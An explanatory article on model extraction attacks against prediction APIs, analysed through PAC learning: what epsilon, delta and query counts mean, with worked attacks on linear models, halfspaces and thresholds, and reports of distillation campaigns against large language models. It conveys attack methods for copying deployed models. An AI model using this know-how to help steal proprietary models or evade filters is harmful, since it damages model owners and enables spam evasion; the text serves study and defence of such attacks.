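# PAC Guarantees in Model Stealing: What Error, Confidence and Query Counts Mean

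## Stealing a model as a learning problem

Model extraction, or model stealing, is an attack in which someone copies a machine-learning model by sending it inputs and reading its outputs. The usual target is a prediction service, where a company trains a model, such as a spam filter, and puts it on a server. Customers send inputs of their choice over the internet, get the model's outputs back and often pay for each query. This is called black-box access because customers never see the model's parameters (the numbers set by training) or its training data. With white-box access, a user can download the model and run it locally. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, looked at five services and found that Amazon and Google, among others, offered only black-box access. Google's minimum price was 50 cents per 1,000 queries.

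The target model, f*, is the secret model. The adversary is the person or firm trying to reproduce it, and the copy is the model the adversary has when the queries end.

The most obvious motive for stealing a model is money. A customer with a good copy can stop paying for queries, and a competitor with one avoids much of the cost of gathering data and training. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) calls this theft and distinguishes it from reconnaissance, where the adversary wants the copy to prepare an attack on the original. For example, a spammer with a copy of a spam filter can test messages on it privately until one gets through. Tramèr and colleagues add a privacy motive, since many methods for inferring facts about the training data work better when the adversary has the model's parameters.

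Stealing a simple model doesn't take many queries. Tramèr and colleagues trained models in their own accounts on commercial services, as stand-ins for a victim's, and then attacked them from outside. One attack on Amazon took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and one on BigML, a smaller service, took 4,013 queries and about 35 minutes. Both copies agreed with their targets on every test input. The services returned a numerical confidence value with each answer, which made the attacks much easier.

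Ten years on, the targets include the largest language models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of running more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Their method was distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs. In September, a joint advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI on "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" (2026) made similar accusations against six companies and listed shorter development times and lower training costs as the benefits. A distiller mostly wants a capable model, though, and may accept one that differs from the original on many inputs.

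Experiments can show how close a copy comes to the original, but only for models that somebody has attacked. A guarantee would have to cover other models too, and learning theory has had a format for such guarantees, PAC learning, since 1984.

### Probably approximately correct

*A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) studies which rules a machine can learn without anyone programming them in. The framework that grew out of it is called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning.

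It has few ingredients. There is an unknown rule, the target f*, which assigns a label such as yes or no to every possible input. The learner knows a hypothesis class F in advance, meaning a set of candidate rules, and knows that the target is one of them. It then receives random labelled examples: inputs x drawn from some probability distribution D, each with its correct label f*(x). The learner does not know D. After enough examples it outputs a rule of its own, f̂, and its error is the probability that f̂ and f* disagree on a fresh input from D. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, gives the success condition in its modern form. For every target in F, every distribution D and every choice of epsilon (ε) and delta (δ) between 0 and 1, the learner's output must satisfy

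Pr[ f̂(x) ≠ f*(x) ] ≤ ε

with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of examples that suffices for this is the sample complexity, and it may grow as epsilon and delta shrink.

The class is assumed to be known because there is nothing to learn without some restriction. Servedio gives the extreme case in which a fresh coin toss decides every label, so past examples, however many, don't help predict the next one.

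The two allowances, epsilon and delta, cover different kinds of failure, which an illustration of Valiant's helps to separate. A learner draws a sample from an urn holding a huge number of marbles to find out which kinds it contains. If one kind accounts for one marble in 10,000, a thousand draws will miss it about nine times in ten. Finding every kind that rare would require drawing nearly all the marbles, so the learner has to be allowed to miss kinds that together make up a small fraction of the urn. Epsilon is the size of that fraction. If another kind makes up a tenth of the urn, twenty draws still miss it about 12% of the time, and a hundred draws miss it about once in 38,000 attempts. The chance of such an unrepresentative sample falls quickly as the sample grows but never reaches zero, and delta is the allowance for it.

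Valiant's definition used a single number, h, to set both confidence and error. The learner had to succeed with probability at least 1 − 1/h, and its rule could miss at most a fraction 1/h of the positive cases, so h = 100 meant 99% confidence and 1% error. He noted that two separate parameters would be more precise. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, used separate parameters for accuracy (epsilon) and confidence (delta), and this version is used today.

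Valiant also saw a connection with code-breaking. In a chosen-plaintext attack, a cryptanalyst picks messages, sees how a secret key encrypts them and tries to work out the encryption function. If a cipher withstands this attack, nobody can feasibly learn its encryption function, even approximately, from any reasonable number of chosen inputs. So if such ciphers exist, some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to learn. The same reasoning applies to model stealing, because whether an attacker can feasibly copy a model depends on the class of functions it belongs to.

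### Queries of the learner's own choosing

The code-breaker in that comparison chooses the inputs, whereas the PAC learner described so far only receives examples drawn from D. Valiant's paper included both kinds of access. A routine called EXAMPLES returned random positive examples, and another called ORACLE returned whether the target's answer was yes on an input the learner chose.

Angluin calls a request of the second sort a membership query, because the answer tells the learner whether the input belongs to the set of inputs for which the target outputs yes. In one of her examples, a learner tries to work out the rules of poker. The target is the set of all pairs of hands in which the first hand beats the second. A membership query names two hands, and the reply is yes or no.

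Choosing the queries can make learning much easier. Suppose a rule's input has 1,000 yes-or-no positions, only three of which affect the answer. Servedio reports that, at least when D is arbitrary, no known method for learning such rules from random examples alone does better than trying every possible triple. With membership queries, a learner can use binary search. It starts with two inputs that get different answers from the target, changes one to match the other in half of the positions where they differ, and queries the target again. The new answer shows which half contains a position that matters, and repeating this leaves a single position after about ten rounds.

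Membership queries can be awkward when a human has to answer them. In Angluin's example, a system learning to recognise tumours would have to fabricate an X-ray for each query, and an expert would have to make sense of it. This problem doesn't arise with a prediction server, which will classify a picture of static just as it would a photograph.

*Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2019) models the adversary as a learner who makes membership queries. The paper draws on active learning, in which the learner chooses which inputs to have labelled. In one version, the learner picks from inputs drawn from D. In the other, query synthesis, the learner may invent any input, including ones that would never occur in practice. An adversary can also invent inputs, and may not know what ordinary customers send, so a theory that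 relied on samples from D would assume knowledge the adversary might lack. An adversary who does have realistic inputs can use those as queries too.

In ordinary PAC learning, the training and test examples come from the same distribution. When the learner makes up its own inputs, this no longer holds, and we have to decide separately how to measure the error.

Angluin also studied stronger kinds of query. In an equivalence query, the learner submits a complete candidate rule and receives either confirmation that it is correct or an input on which it is wrong. Such queries would be very useful for stealing a model, but Chandrasekaran and colleagues found no prediction service that offered them.

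### Halfspaces

The standard small example in this literature is the halfspace, a classifier that answers according to the side of a flat boundary on which the input lies. Each input is a list of d numbers, x = (x₁, …, x_d). The classifier has a secret list of weights w of the same length. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the products and reports only the sign of the sum:

f_w(x) = +1 if w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d ≥ 0, and −1 otherwise.

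With w = (0.6, 0.8), the input (1, −0.5) gives 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and gets the label +1. The input (−1, 0.5) gives −0.2 and gets −1. Doubling all the weights would change no label, so the convention is to scale w to length 1. The w here already has length 1, since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. We can picture w as an arrow at right angles to the boundary, which passes through the origin. Many authors add a constant to the sum, which lets the boundary sit elsewhere. The hypothesis class consists of all such classifiers for a given d, and stealing one means finding the direction of its w.

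In two dimensions, the arrow w points somewhere on a circle. The answer to a query x is +1 if w is within a right angle of x, so the first answer rules out half of the possible directions. The adversary then picks each new x so that the line perpendicular to x cuts the remaining arc in half. After eleven queries, the arc is narrower than 0.2 degrees. Random queries would mostly return answers the adversary could already predict.

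### The extraction experiment

Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that an adversary querying a service that returns only labels is in the membership-query setting of learning theory, and they built some of their attacks on earlier algorithms from that field. They also defined two ways of measuring how much a copy differs from its target. But they set no threshold for the error and no probability of staying below it, so they did not define when an attack counts as successful. Chandrasekaran and colleagues set out to fill that gap with a cryptography-style experiment that has a yes-or-no outcome.

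Before it starts, four things are on the table: the hypothesis class F, an error function Err that assigns a number to every possible copy, a threshold epsilon and a query budget q. The server holds one particular target f* from F. Then:

1. The adversary receives a description of F and access to the server's query interface.
2. In each round the adversary sends an input x of its choice and gets back f*(x). It may use all the earlier answers in choosing the next input.
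3. After at most q queries the adversary outputs a copy f̂.
4. The result of the experiment is 1 if Err(f̂) ≤ ε, and 0 if not.

An adversary implements an *epsilon-extraction attack of complexity q and confidence γ* (gamma) against the class F if

Pr[ the experiment's result is 1 ] ≥ γ for every f* in F.

The probability here is over the adversary's own random choices, and gamma plays the part of 1 − δ.

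An adversary can steal a linear regression model exactly. The target computes a₀ + a₁x₁ + … + a_d x_d and returns the value. For d = 2, the adversary queries (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), receives a₀, a₀ + a₁ and a₀ + a₂, and finds all three parameters by subtraction. In general, d + 1 well-chosen queries give enough equations to solve for the d + 1 parameters. This is a 0-extraction attack with complexity d + 1 and confidence 1, which means it has no error and no chance of failure, the best result the definition allows. A halfspace returns only a sign, so the adversary has to accept an epsilon above zero.

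The definition requires an attack to succeed for every f* in F, with the attack and its query budget fixed before the target is chosen. An adversary that makes no queries and always outputs the same model perfectly copies a server holding that model, but it fails against nearly all others and so does not meet the definition. The same requirement means that one hard target can break the guarantee for a whole class. Angluin gives the example of rules that output yes on exactly one string of n bits. For n = 20, an algorithm that must identify every such rule exactly needs 1,048,575 membership queries in the worst case, though it might guess the string on its first query. This gives a defender limited protection, because any two of these rules differ on less than 0.000002 of all strings. If copy and target are allowed to differ on at least that share of strings (epsilon), an adversary can succeed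 without any queries by outputting any rule in the class.

The definition limits the number of queries but not the computing time. Valiant, by contrast, required his learners to finish in a feasible number of steps. Servedio notes that for any finite class a modest number of examples suffices if the learner can search the entire class for a rule that fits them, but that this search is often hopelessly slow. An attack can therefore have a small q and still take too long for anyone to carry out.

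### A learner is already an attack

Chandrasekaran and colleagues link model extraction to learning theory in their Observation 1. Suppose a query-synthesis learner for F uses q(ε, δ) queries and, for any target in F, outputs a rule with error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Then some adversary implements ε-extraction against F with complexity q(ε, δ) and confidence 1 − δ.

For the proof, let the adversary run the learner. Whenever the learner wants a label for some x, the adversary sends x to the server and passes the answer back. The learner was built to work with an oracle that returns f*(x), and the server returns exactly that, so the learner behaves as it would in the theory. It never asks for a sample from D, which the adversary might be unable to supply. Hence

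Pr[ result is 1 ] = Pr[ adversary outputs f̂ with Err(f̂) ≤ ε ] = Pr[ learner outputs f̂ with Err(f̂) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ.

Epsilon, delta and the query count carry over unchanged from the learning algorithm to the attack. The argument is nearly a tautology, but it is useful because it lets people use existing learning algorithms to steal models. For example, Kushilevitz and Mansour's algorithm for learning Boolean decision trees works unmodified as an attack on any server that hosts one, and the number of queries it needs grows only polynomially with the size of the tree.

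However, a learning result applied to model stealing is only as strong as the original result. For halfspaces, Chandrasekaran and colleagues use a query-synthesis algorithm from Alabdulmohsin and colleagues and assign the resulting attack a confidence of 1. The query count behind that figure comes from experiments, so the result about model stealing is also an empirical finding rather than a theorem.

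The July 2026 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* still describes how researchers came to treat extraction as active learning. It also covers a newer approach, which compares an attack's query count with that of an ideal strategy designed by someone who already knows the target.

The observation assumes that the adversary knows the class and that the target belongs to it. A service may not disclose the class. In 2016 Google did not disclose which training algorithm its service used, and Amazon documented its own only in part, although Tramèr and colleagues worked out Amazon's model type by querying the service. The target may also lie outside the class. If the adversary searches among halfspaces while the server runs a decision tree, there may be no halfspace within epsilon of the target, in which case no number of queries will find one.

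The interface must also accept any query the learner chooses. Some services take raw input such as text and convert it into numbers with their own procedure, so an adversary who wants the answer at an exact point may not know what to send.

Finally, the server has to answer correctly. The second equality in the proof holds because the learner's guarantee was proved for exactly the replies the server gives. If the server sometimes returns a wrong label on purpose, that step fails, and the adversary needs either a learner that tolerates wrong labels or a way to recover the correct ones.

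## Choosing what epsilon measures

The extraction experiment doesn't specify its error function, Err, so "error at most epsilon" has no definite meaning until one is chosen. The same copy's error can vary widely with that choice. Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of a classifier of clothing images, giving the adversary every detail of the target's training except its random choices. Agreement with the target was 93.4% on ordinary test images, 67.1% on images altered slightly to cause mistakes, and 60.2% on random pixels. Epsilon is therefore about 7%, 33% or 40%, depending on which images are used to measure error.

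Chandrasekaran and colleagues use different error functions for different hypothesis classes, but they always choose the function before the attack. An adversary who could choose it afterwards would pick the one that made the copy look best.

### Disagreement, and on which inputs

For a classifier the natural choice is the disagreement error used in PAC learning:

Err_D(f̂) = Pr_{x∼D}[ f̂(x) ≠ f*(x) ].

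This still leaves the input distribution D to choose. Tramèr and colleagues reported two versions. Their test error is the share of a held-out test set T on which the models differ,

R_test = (number of x in T with f̂(x) ≠ f*(x)) / |T|,

and it stands in for disagreement on the inputs customers send. Their uniform error, R_unif, is the same fraction for inputs drawn uniformly from the whole feature space. They found that 10,000 such inputs gave stable estimates.

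A copied model's error can be higher on test data than on uniform inputs, or the reverse. In one attack on decision trees, the copy of a spam filter matched its target on 100% of uniform inputs but only 87.2% of test emails. The copy of a tree trained on a survey about steak matched on 92.45% of test inputs but only 86.4% of uniform ones. A decision tree divides the input space into boxes, one for each leaf, and this attack told the leaves apart by the label and confidence value they returned. The spam tree had 219 leaves but only 78 distinct combinations of label and confidence, so the attack could miss some of the splits. A box it got wrong might take up almost none of the input space and still contain many real emails.

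The gap is much wider for images. In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) estimated that for classifiers of CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs, a random input has a 0.00001% chance (one in ten million) of landing in the region that matters for the task. A copy could mislabel everything in that region and still have a uniform error below one in a million.

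A bound on one distribution carries over to another if the two overlap enough. Suppose customers' inputs never fall in any region more than C times as often as uniform inputs do. Then an error of ε on uniform inputs means an error of at most C × ε on customers' inputs. With C = 50, a 1% error on uniform inputs allows up to 50% on customers' inputs. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (Sharma, 2026) uses a bound of this kind and shows that when no finite C exists, a classifier with zero error on the first distribution can still make errors on the second. For instance, customers might send only whole numbers, which a uniform draw from a continuous range has zero probability of producing.

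The choice of D also affects how hard the model is to copy. Shafran and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier on a plane. Its boundary is a straight line in the middle, where all the relevant inputs lie, and bends several times further out. One number describes the middle section, and two data points are enough to find it. The full boundary in their most complicated version has nine parameters and takes at least ten points. An adversary has to learn the whole boundary unless they know where the relevant inputs lie.

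### What a small epsilon can hide

Epsilon can be misleading even when measured on the right distribution. Suppose 1% of payments are fraudulent and the target detects fraud perfectly. A copy that never flags anything is useless, but it disagrees with the target on only 1% of payments, so the adversary achieves epsilon = 0.01 without sending a query.

In general, if the target flags a share p of all inputs, a disagreement error of ε guarantees only that

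Pr[ f̂(x) ≠ f*(x), given that the target flags x ] ≤ ε / p.

With p = 0.01, epsilon must be at most 0.001 to guarantee that the copy flags at least 90% of what the target flags. If only one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent, epsilon must be at most 0.00001.

One way around this is to redefine Err as the average of two disagreement rates, one for inputs the target flags and one for inputs it doesn't. The copy that never flags anything then has an error of 50%. The adversary now needs to find a fair number of inputs that the target flags, which can be as slow as searching for the single string in Angluin's example. Jagielski and colleagues show that small neural networks can also contain an exception that is just as hard to find. If the output is zero unless three pixels, each with 256 possible values, are all set correctly, finding a nonzero output can take on the order of 16.8 million queries.

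### Agreement with the target and agreement with the truth

All these errors compare the copy with the target, which makes mistakes of its own. Jagielski and colleagues separate fidelity, meaning agreement with the target, from accuracy, meaning agreement with the true label y:

fidelity = Pr[ f̂(x) = f*(x) ], accuracy = Pr[ f̂(x) = y ].

*In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) illustrates the difference between accuracy and fidelity with three lines through a cloud of labelled points. The target's line misclassifies four points. A second line, at a slightly different angle, classifies every point as the target does, including those four, so its fidelity on these points is perfect. The third line classifies every point correctly, so it is more accurate than the target but has lower fidelity than the second line.

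An epsilon-extraction attack measured by disagreement guarantees fidelity, and some accuracy comes with it. Whenever the copy is wrong about an input, either the target is wrong about it too or the two models disagree. By the union bound (the probability that at least one of several things happens is at most the sum of their probabilities),

Pr[ f̂(x) ≠ y ] ≤ Pr[ f*(x) ≠ y ] + Pr[ f̂(x) ≠ f*(x) ] ≤ Pr[ f*(x) ≠ y ] + ε.

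If the target is wrong 5% of the time and epsilon is 1%, the copy is wrong at most 6% of the time. All these probabilities have to refer to the same distribution, so a 1% disagreement on random pixels can't be added to the target's error rate on photographs.

Good accuracy, however, doesn't guarantee good fidelity. Two classifiers that are each wrong on 5% of inputs may be wrong on different ones, and so disagree on up to 10%. Two models also disagree at least as often as their accuracies differ. Chandrasekaran and colleagues attacked a decision tree for the steak survey that was right 52.1% of the time, and their copy was right 73.1% of the time. If both figures come from the same test inputs, the copy disagrees with its target on at least 21% of them. In that case, the copy would suit an attacker who wanted a working model, but the attack fails by disagreement error for every epsilon below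 0.21.

### Halfspaces: from an angle to a disagreement rate

An adversary who doesn't know D can't compute the disagreement on it. For halfspaces, Chandrasekaran and colleagues instead use the geometric error, which involves no distribution at all. It is the distance between the tips of the two unit-length weight vectors, w for the copy and w* for the target:

Err₂(f_w) = ‖w* − w‖₂ = 2 sin(θ/2),

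where θ is the angle between them.

This converts exactly into disagreement if the distribution of inputs is rotationally symmetric, meaning that it looks the same after any rotation about the origin. A Gaussian with equal spread in every direction is one example. Take the plane that contains both weight vectors. The two boundaries cut this plane in two lines through the origin that meet at angle θ. The classifiers disagree on inputs that fall between the lines, in two opposite wedges of angle θ each. Since every direction is equally likely,

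Pr[ f_w(x) ≠ f_w*(x) ] = 2θ / 2π = θ / π.

Sharma gives this formula for every rotationally symmetric distribution that puts no probability on the origin. A geometric error of 0.1 corresponds to an angle of 0.1 radians (5.7 degrees) and a disagreement of 0.1/π, or about 3.2%. In experiments, Chandrasekaran and colleagues reduced the geometric error to 0.0001, which would mean one disagreement in about 31,000 inputs.

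Real data are rarely symmetric, though. For example, the first of two independent Gaussian features might have ten times the standard deviation of the second, perhaps only because of the units. A geometric error of 0.1 still turns the boundary by 5.7 degrees. If the target is w* = (0, 1), the boundary runs along the first axis, where most of the inputs are, and the turn changes about 25% of the labels. If the target is w* = (1, 0), the same turn changes about 0.3%.

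This example is easy to fix by dividing each feature by its spread, adjusting the weights to match, and measuring the angle again. A similar change of coordinates works for any distribution that is a stretched version of a symmetric one. But it requires knowing how customers' inputs vary, and geometric error was attractive because it didn't require that knowledge.

For an arbitrary distribution, the angle alone is almost no guide to disagreement, because all of the inputs might lie between the two boundaries, or none of them. Chandrasekaran and colleagues concede that geometric error often does not correlate directly with the error on real data. Gollakota, Klivans and colleagues (2023), in *An Efficient Tester-Learner for Halfspaces*, handle the same problem by testing a sample of the inputs. If the sample passes, the disagreement is at most a constant times the angle, and samples from a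 standard Gaussian pass with high probability.

Bounding the angle using the disagreement is sometimes easier. *Log-concave* distributions are a broad family that includes the Gaussian and the uniform distribution on any convex shape. If such a distribution has mean zero and equal, uncorrelated spread in all directions, the disagreement is at least a fixed constant times the angle. *Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions* (2012) uses this fact throughout. So a copy that rarely disagrees with its target on these inputs must have a small geometric error.

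All of this assumes that both boundaries pass through the origin. Suppose the target answers yes when x₁ ≥ 0 and the copy answers yes when x₁ ≥ 1. The boundaries are parallel, so the angle between them is zero, yet the models disagree on 34% of standard Gaussian inputs. *Agnostic Proper Learning of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* (2021) proves that θ/π is still a lower bound on the disagreement when only one boundary passes through the origin. An adversary needs an upper bound, so Err has to include the offset as well as the angle.

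### Distance between parameters, and worst-case error

When the target returns a number instead of a label, we can compare parameters. For linear regression, Chandrasekaran and colleagues add up the differences between the copy's parameters and the target's:

Err(f_a) = |a₀ − a₀*| + |a₁ − a₁*| + … + |a_d − a_d*|.

If every feature lies between −1 and 1, an error in a parameter changes the output by at most the size of that error, so the outputs of two models at parameter distance ε differ by at most ε. If the features can be as large as 1,000, the outputs can differ by 1,000 × ε.

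Neural networks don't have this direct link between parameters and behaviour. Many consist of ReLU units, which add a constant to a weighted sum of their inputs and output the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Doubling the constant and all the weights going into a unit, then halving the weights coming out, leaves the network's output the same for every input. Reordering the units in a layer, along with their weights, also changes nothing. Two networks can therefore have very different parameters and behave identically, and Jagielski and colleagues point out that an adversary can't determine which of them is on the server, however many queries it makes. Anyone who measures parameter distance has to match up the units and their scales first.

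The strictest measure is the worst-case error, the largest difference between the two outputs over all allowed inputs:

Err_max(f̂) = max over x of |f̂(x) − f*(x)|.

Worst-case error is the largest difference between the copy and the target on any input. It doesn't depend on a distribution, and the average difference on any distribution can't exceed it. If the target returns only labels, the worst-case error is zero when the copy agrees with it on every input and at its maximum otherwise.

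Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, measured the error of attacks on small networks in several ways. An earlier attack on a network with 210 parameters had recovered every weight to within about 0.0002. The copy's outputs differed from the original's by at most 0.0008 on all but one input in a billion, but by about 0.09 in the worst case. Carlini and colleagues' own attack reduced the worst-case difference on that network to about four trillionths, using 65,000 queries instead of four million. They call a bound that may fail on a share δ of inputs (ε, δ)-functional equivalence. This δ is different from the δ of PAC learning.

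Epsilon can also measure either an absolute or a relative difference. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) divides the difference by the target's output. An error of 0.01 then counts as 1% where the target returns 1, and as 1,000% where it returns 0.001. For services that return class probabilities, Tramèr and colleagues also compared the probabilities using total variation distance.

### Which measure for which aim

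Someone who wants to stop paying for queries needs a copy that works on their own inputs. Epsilon should measure how often the copy disagrees with the target on those inputs if they want the target's answers, but accuracy is enough if they only want correct ones. Shafran and colleagues would count this kind of theft as a success if the copy matches the target's accuracy and costs less than developing a model.

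A spammer who wants messages that slip past the filter cares about unusual inputs close to its decision boundary, and the disagreement rate on ordinary traffic is a poor estimate of the rate on those inputs. The clothing classifiers, for example, disagreed on 7% of ordinary images but 33% of altered ones.

For halfspaces, geometric error suits this spammer well. If the copy lets a message x through, the sum w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d equals some positive margin m (taking +1 as the label for legitimate mail). Replacing w by w* changes this sum by at most the geometric error times the length of x. If m is larger than that, the target lets x through as well, whatever the distribution of ordinary messages. For example, with a geometric error of 0.0001 and a message vector of length 10, any margin above 0.001 is enough.

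Other adversaries want the model's internals. Jagielski and colleagues mention one who inspects a network's internal representations for attributes of the input that it was never meant to learn. This adversary needs a copy that agrees with the target on every input, or one whose parameters are close to the target's once the units are matched. Inferring whether a particular record was in the training data depends on the target's confidence values, so epsilon should then compare numerical outputs, because two models can give the same labels with quite different confidence.

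### When the target lies outside the class

So far the hypothesis class has contained the target, which learning theorists call the realizable case. Some copy in the class then has zero error, and with enough queries epsilon can be as small as the adversary likes. If the adversary has guessed the wrong class G, the best it can do is

opt = min over g in G of Err(g),

the error of the closest model in G. An agnostic guarantee, which makes no assumption about where the target lies, has the form

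Err(f̂) ≤ opt + ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.

Here epsilon bounds only the excess over the best available copy.

Suppose the target is a small decision tree on two features that outputs yes only if both are positive, and the input distribution is rotationally symmetric. The target outputs yes on a quarter of inputs. Every halfspace with its boundary through the origin outputs yes on half of them, so it disagrees with the target on at least a quarter. An adversary who searches among these halfspaces with epsilon set to 1% is guaranteed a copy that disagrees with the target on at most 26% of inputs. More queries can reduce the 1%, but the other 25% is opt, the lowest disagreement any of these halfspaces can achieve. The bound on the copy's true error also includes opt, since it is the sum of the target's own error, opt and epsilon.

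Agnostic guarantees can also be weaker than opt + ε. Gollakota and colleagues review results on fitting a halfspace to random examples with arbitrary labels. Even on Gaussian inputs, the running time needed to reach opt + ε grows exponentially in 1/ε. The faster algorithms guarantee only a constant multiple of opt, plus ε. If opt is 25% and the constant is 2, the error bound is above 50%, which is no better than random guessing.

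The problem remains even for someone who can read the target's weights. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) studies the easier task of finding a model in G that rarely disagrees with a known source model on inputs from an unknown distribution. If G contains models arbitrarily close to every possible source, a number of sample inputs proportional to log(1/δ)/ε is enough for any two countable classes, however complicated. In the agnostic version, some classes cannot be handled with any finite number of samples.

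An adversary can lower opt by searching a richer class. Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite earlier work in which an attacker copied a linear classifier with a deep neural network. But a richer class usually takes more queries to search. They also say it is unclear how well query-synthesis learners work when the target comes from a different class, and suggest that a server might exploit this by answering with a kind of model the adversary doesn't expect. The adversary couldn't detect the mismatch from epsilon or the query count, since neither includes opt, and would have to compare the finished copy with the target on fresh inputs.

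## What delta promises and what it does not

An extraction attack can fail on a given run even when the target lies in the class and everyone agrees on the error function. Delta limits the probability of such a failure. To interpret it, we need to know what varies between runs and what stays the same.

### What is random

Suppose the target takes a number between 0 and 1 and answers yes if the number is at least t, a secret threshold. The adversary sends 149 uniformly random numbers. The smallest one that gets a yes becomes the copy's threshold (or 1, if none does). The copy then answers no between t and its own threshold, where the target answers yes, and agrees with the target everywhere else. If customers' inputs are uniform too, the disagreement error is the distance between the two thresholds. It exceeds 0.02 only if all 149 numbers miss the stretch from t to t + 0.02. Each number misses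 it with probability 0.98, so

Pr[ error > 0.02 ] = 0.98¹⁴⁹ ≈ 0.049.

The attack therefore achieves epsilon = 0.02 with delta = 0.05.

This probability is over repeated runs against the same t, with new random numbers each time. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025), which studies how to learn rules about strings, writes the set of possible runs as (A*)^m × {0,1}^r. Each run consists of m strings from the set A* of all strings, plus r coin flips by the learner. Epsilon concerns a different probability, over a single new string, with the learner's rule held fixed. For the threshold attack, delta is a probability over lists of 149 numbers, and epsilon is one over single numbers.

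Chance can also enter through which real emails an adversary happens to collect as queries, or through noise the server adds to its answers. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues let the server return wrong labels at random, they also include in their proof the chance that those labels mislead the adversary, which adds the second delta in "1 minus 2 delta."

For each fixed threshold t, at least 95% of runs succeed. Delta is not the share of targets on which the attack fails, because the guarantee does not assume that servers pick their models from a distribution. An attack that always failed on 5% of targets and always worked on the rest would have a confidence of 0, because the definition uses the worst target in the class. Other targets may be easier. For example, the threshold attack never fails when t is above 0.98, because the copy's threshold is at most 1.

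Proofs that a learner needs many queries rely on the PAC guarantee having to hold for every target. For example, *PAC Learning with Query Feedback* (2026) picks the target at random from a specially built family and shows that any learner with too few rounds of queries has error above epsilon with an average probability above 1/8. The probability must then be above 1/8 for at least one target in the family, which rules out a delta of 1/8.

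Whoever picks the target must also pick it without knowing the adversary's random choices. The 149 numbers cut the interval into 150 gaps, and on average about seven of these are wider than 0.02. If the adversary used a published random seed, a defender could work out the numbers in advance and make the attack fail almost every time by placing t at the lower end of a wide gap.

### Four readings of the same numbers

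If epsilon is 0.02 and delta is 0.05, an adversary about to run the attack has at least a 95% chance of getting a copy that disagrees with the server's model on at most 2% of inputs, whichever model in the class the server holds.

The 95% is the minimum probability that the attack succeeds, not the copy's accuracy. A successful copy agrees with the target on at least 98% of inputs, and its accuracy on the true labels also depends on the target's own accuracy. In the threshold attack, about half of all runs produce a copy with an error below 0.5%.

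"The copy is wrong on 5% of inputs" also mistakes a share of runs for a share of inputs. Even the failed runs of the threshold attack have an average error below 3%. Other attacks may fail much more badly, since delta doesn't limit the error of a failed copy. An attack that returned a perfect copy 95% of the time and a useless one otherwise would meet the same guarantee. We can combine the two numbers into one about inputs, though. If the adversary runs the attack and then tries the copy on one fresh input, the probability of a disagreement is at most

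(1 − δ) × ε + δ = 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 = 6.9%.

The 95% describes the procedure that produces copies, so the most tempting mistake is to say "we can be 95% sure about this copy". Statisticians have long tried to correct the same mistake about confidence intervals. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* distinguishes the random procedure from the interval it produces, which is fixed once computed. That interval either contains the true value or doesn't, and the 95% is the share of such intervals that would contain it over many studies. A systematic review, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, found wording that suggests the mistake even in statements that published papers had presented as correct.

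In the threshold attack, the adversary can judge the copy better after the run than before it, because the answers place t between the largest number that got a no and the smallest that got a yes. If these two numbers are at most 0.02 apart, the copy is certainly good enough. For any t between 0.02 and 0.98, this happens in about 80% of runs. In the other 20%, the gap is wider than 0.02, and about one copy in four fails.

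To give one particular copy a probability of being good, the adversary also needs a prior distribution, which is an assumption about how likely each target is. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* makes this point about intervals. If every t was equally likely before the attack and the two numbers turn out to be 0.04 apart, then t is equally likely to be anywhere between them, and the copy has a 50% chance of being within epsilon.

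### The delta of the cryptanalysts

In one neighbouring literature, delta really is a share of inputs. Carlini and colleagues, who treat the recovery of a network's weights as a problem in code-breaking, call two models f and g *(ε, δ)-functionally equivalent* on a set of inputs S if

Pr_{x∈S}[ |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ.

Only the input x is random in this definition, which compares two finished models and applies even if neither came from an attack. With the earlier numbers, it means that the two outputs are within 0.02 of each other on at least 95% of inputs. It doesn't measure how often an attack produces such a copy.

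For a classifier with labels 0 and 1, two outputs that differ by less than 1 are the same label. The cryptanalysts' delta then bounds the disagreement error, which is the job of *epsilon* in PAC learning. In their notation, the threshold attack has at least a 95% chance of producing a (0, 0.02)-functionally equivalent copy. If the target returns numbers, a full guarantee needs three parameters. With ξ (xi) for the share of inputs, it is

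Pr over runs [ Pr over x [ |f̂(x) − f*(x)| ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − ξ ] ≥ 1 − δ.

Carlini and colleagues mostly report epsilon for a delta of one in a billion. To measure it, they compared copy and target on a billion random inputs and took the largest difference. This measurement has its own PAC-style delta of 37%, which is the chance that copy and target differ by more than that amount on more than one input in a billion. Reducing that chance to 5% would take three billion inputs. They also report epsilon for a delta of zero, which is the worst-case error. Computing this exactly is infeasible in general, so they derived an upper bound by comparing the copy's weights with the target's.

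The definition does not account for runs that fail outright. When an earlier attack failed in ten attempts to recover a 420-parameter network, Carlini and colleagues recorded epsilon as infinity and explained why in a note.

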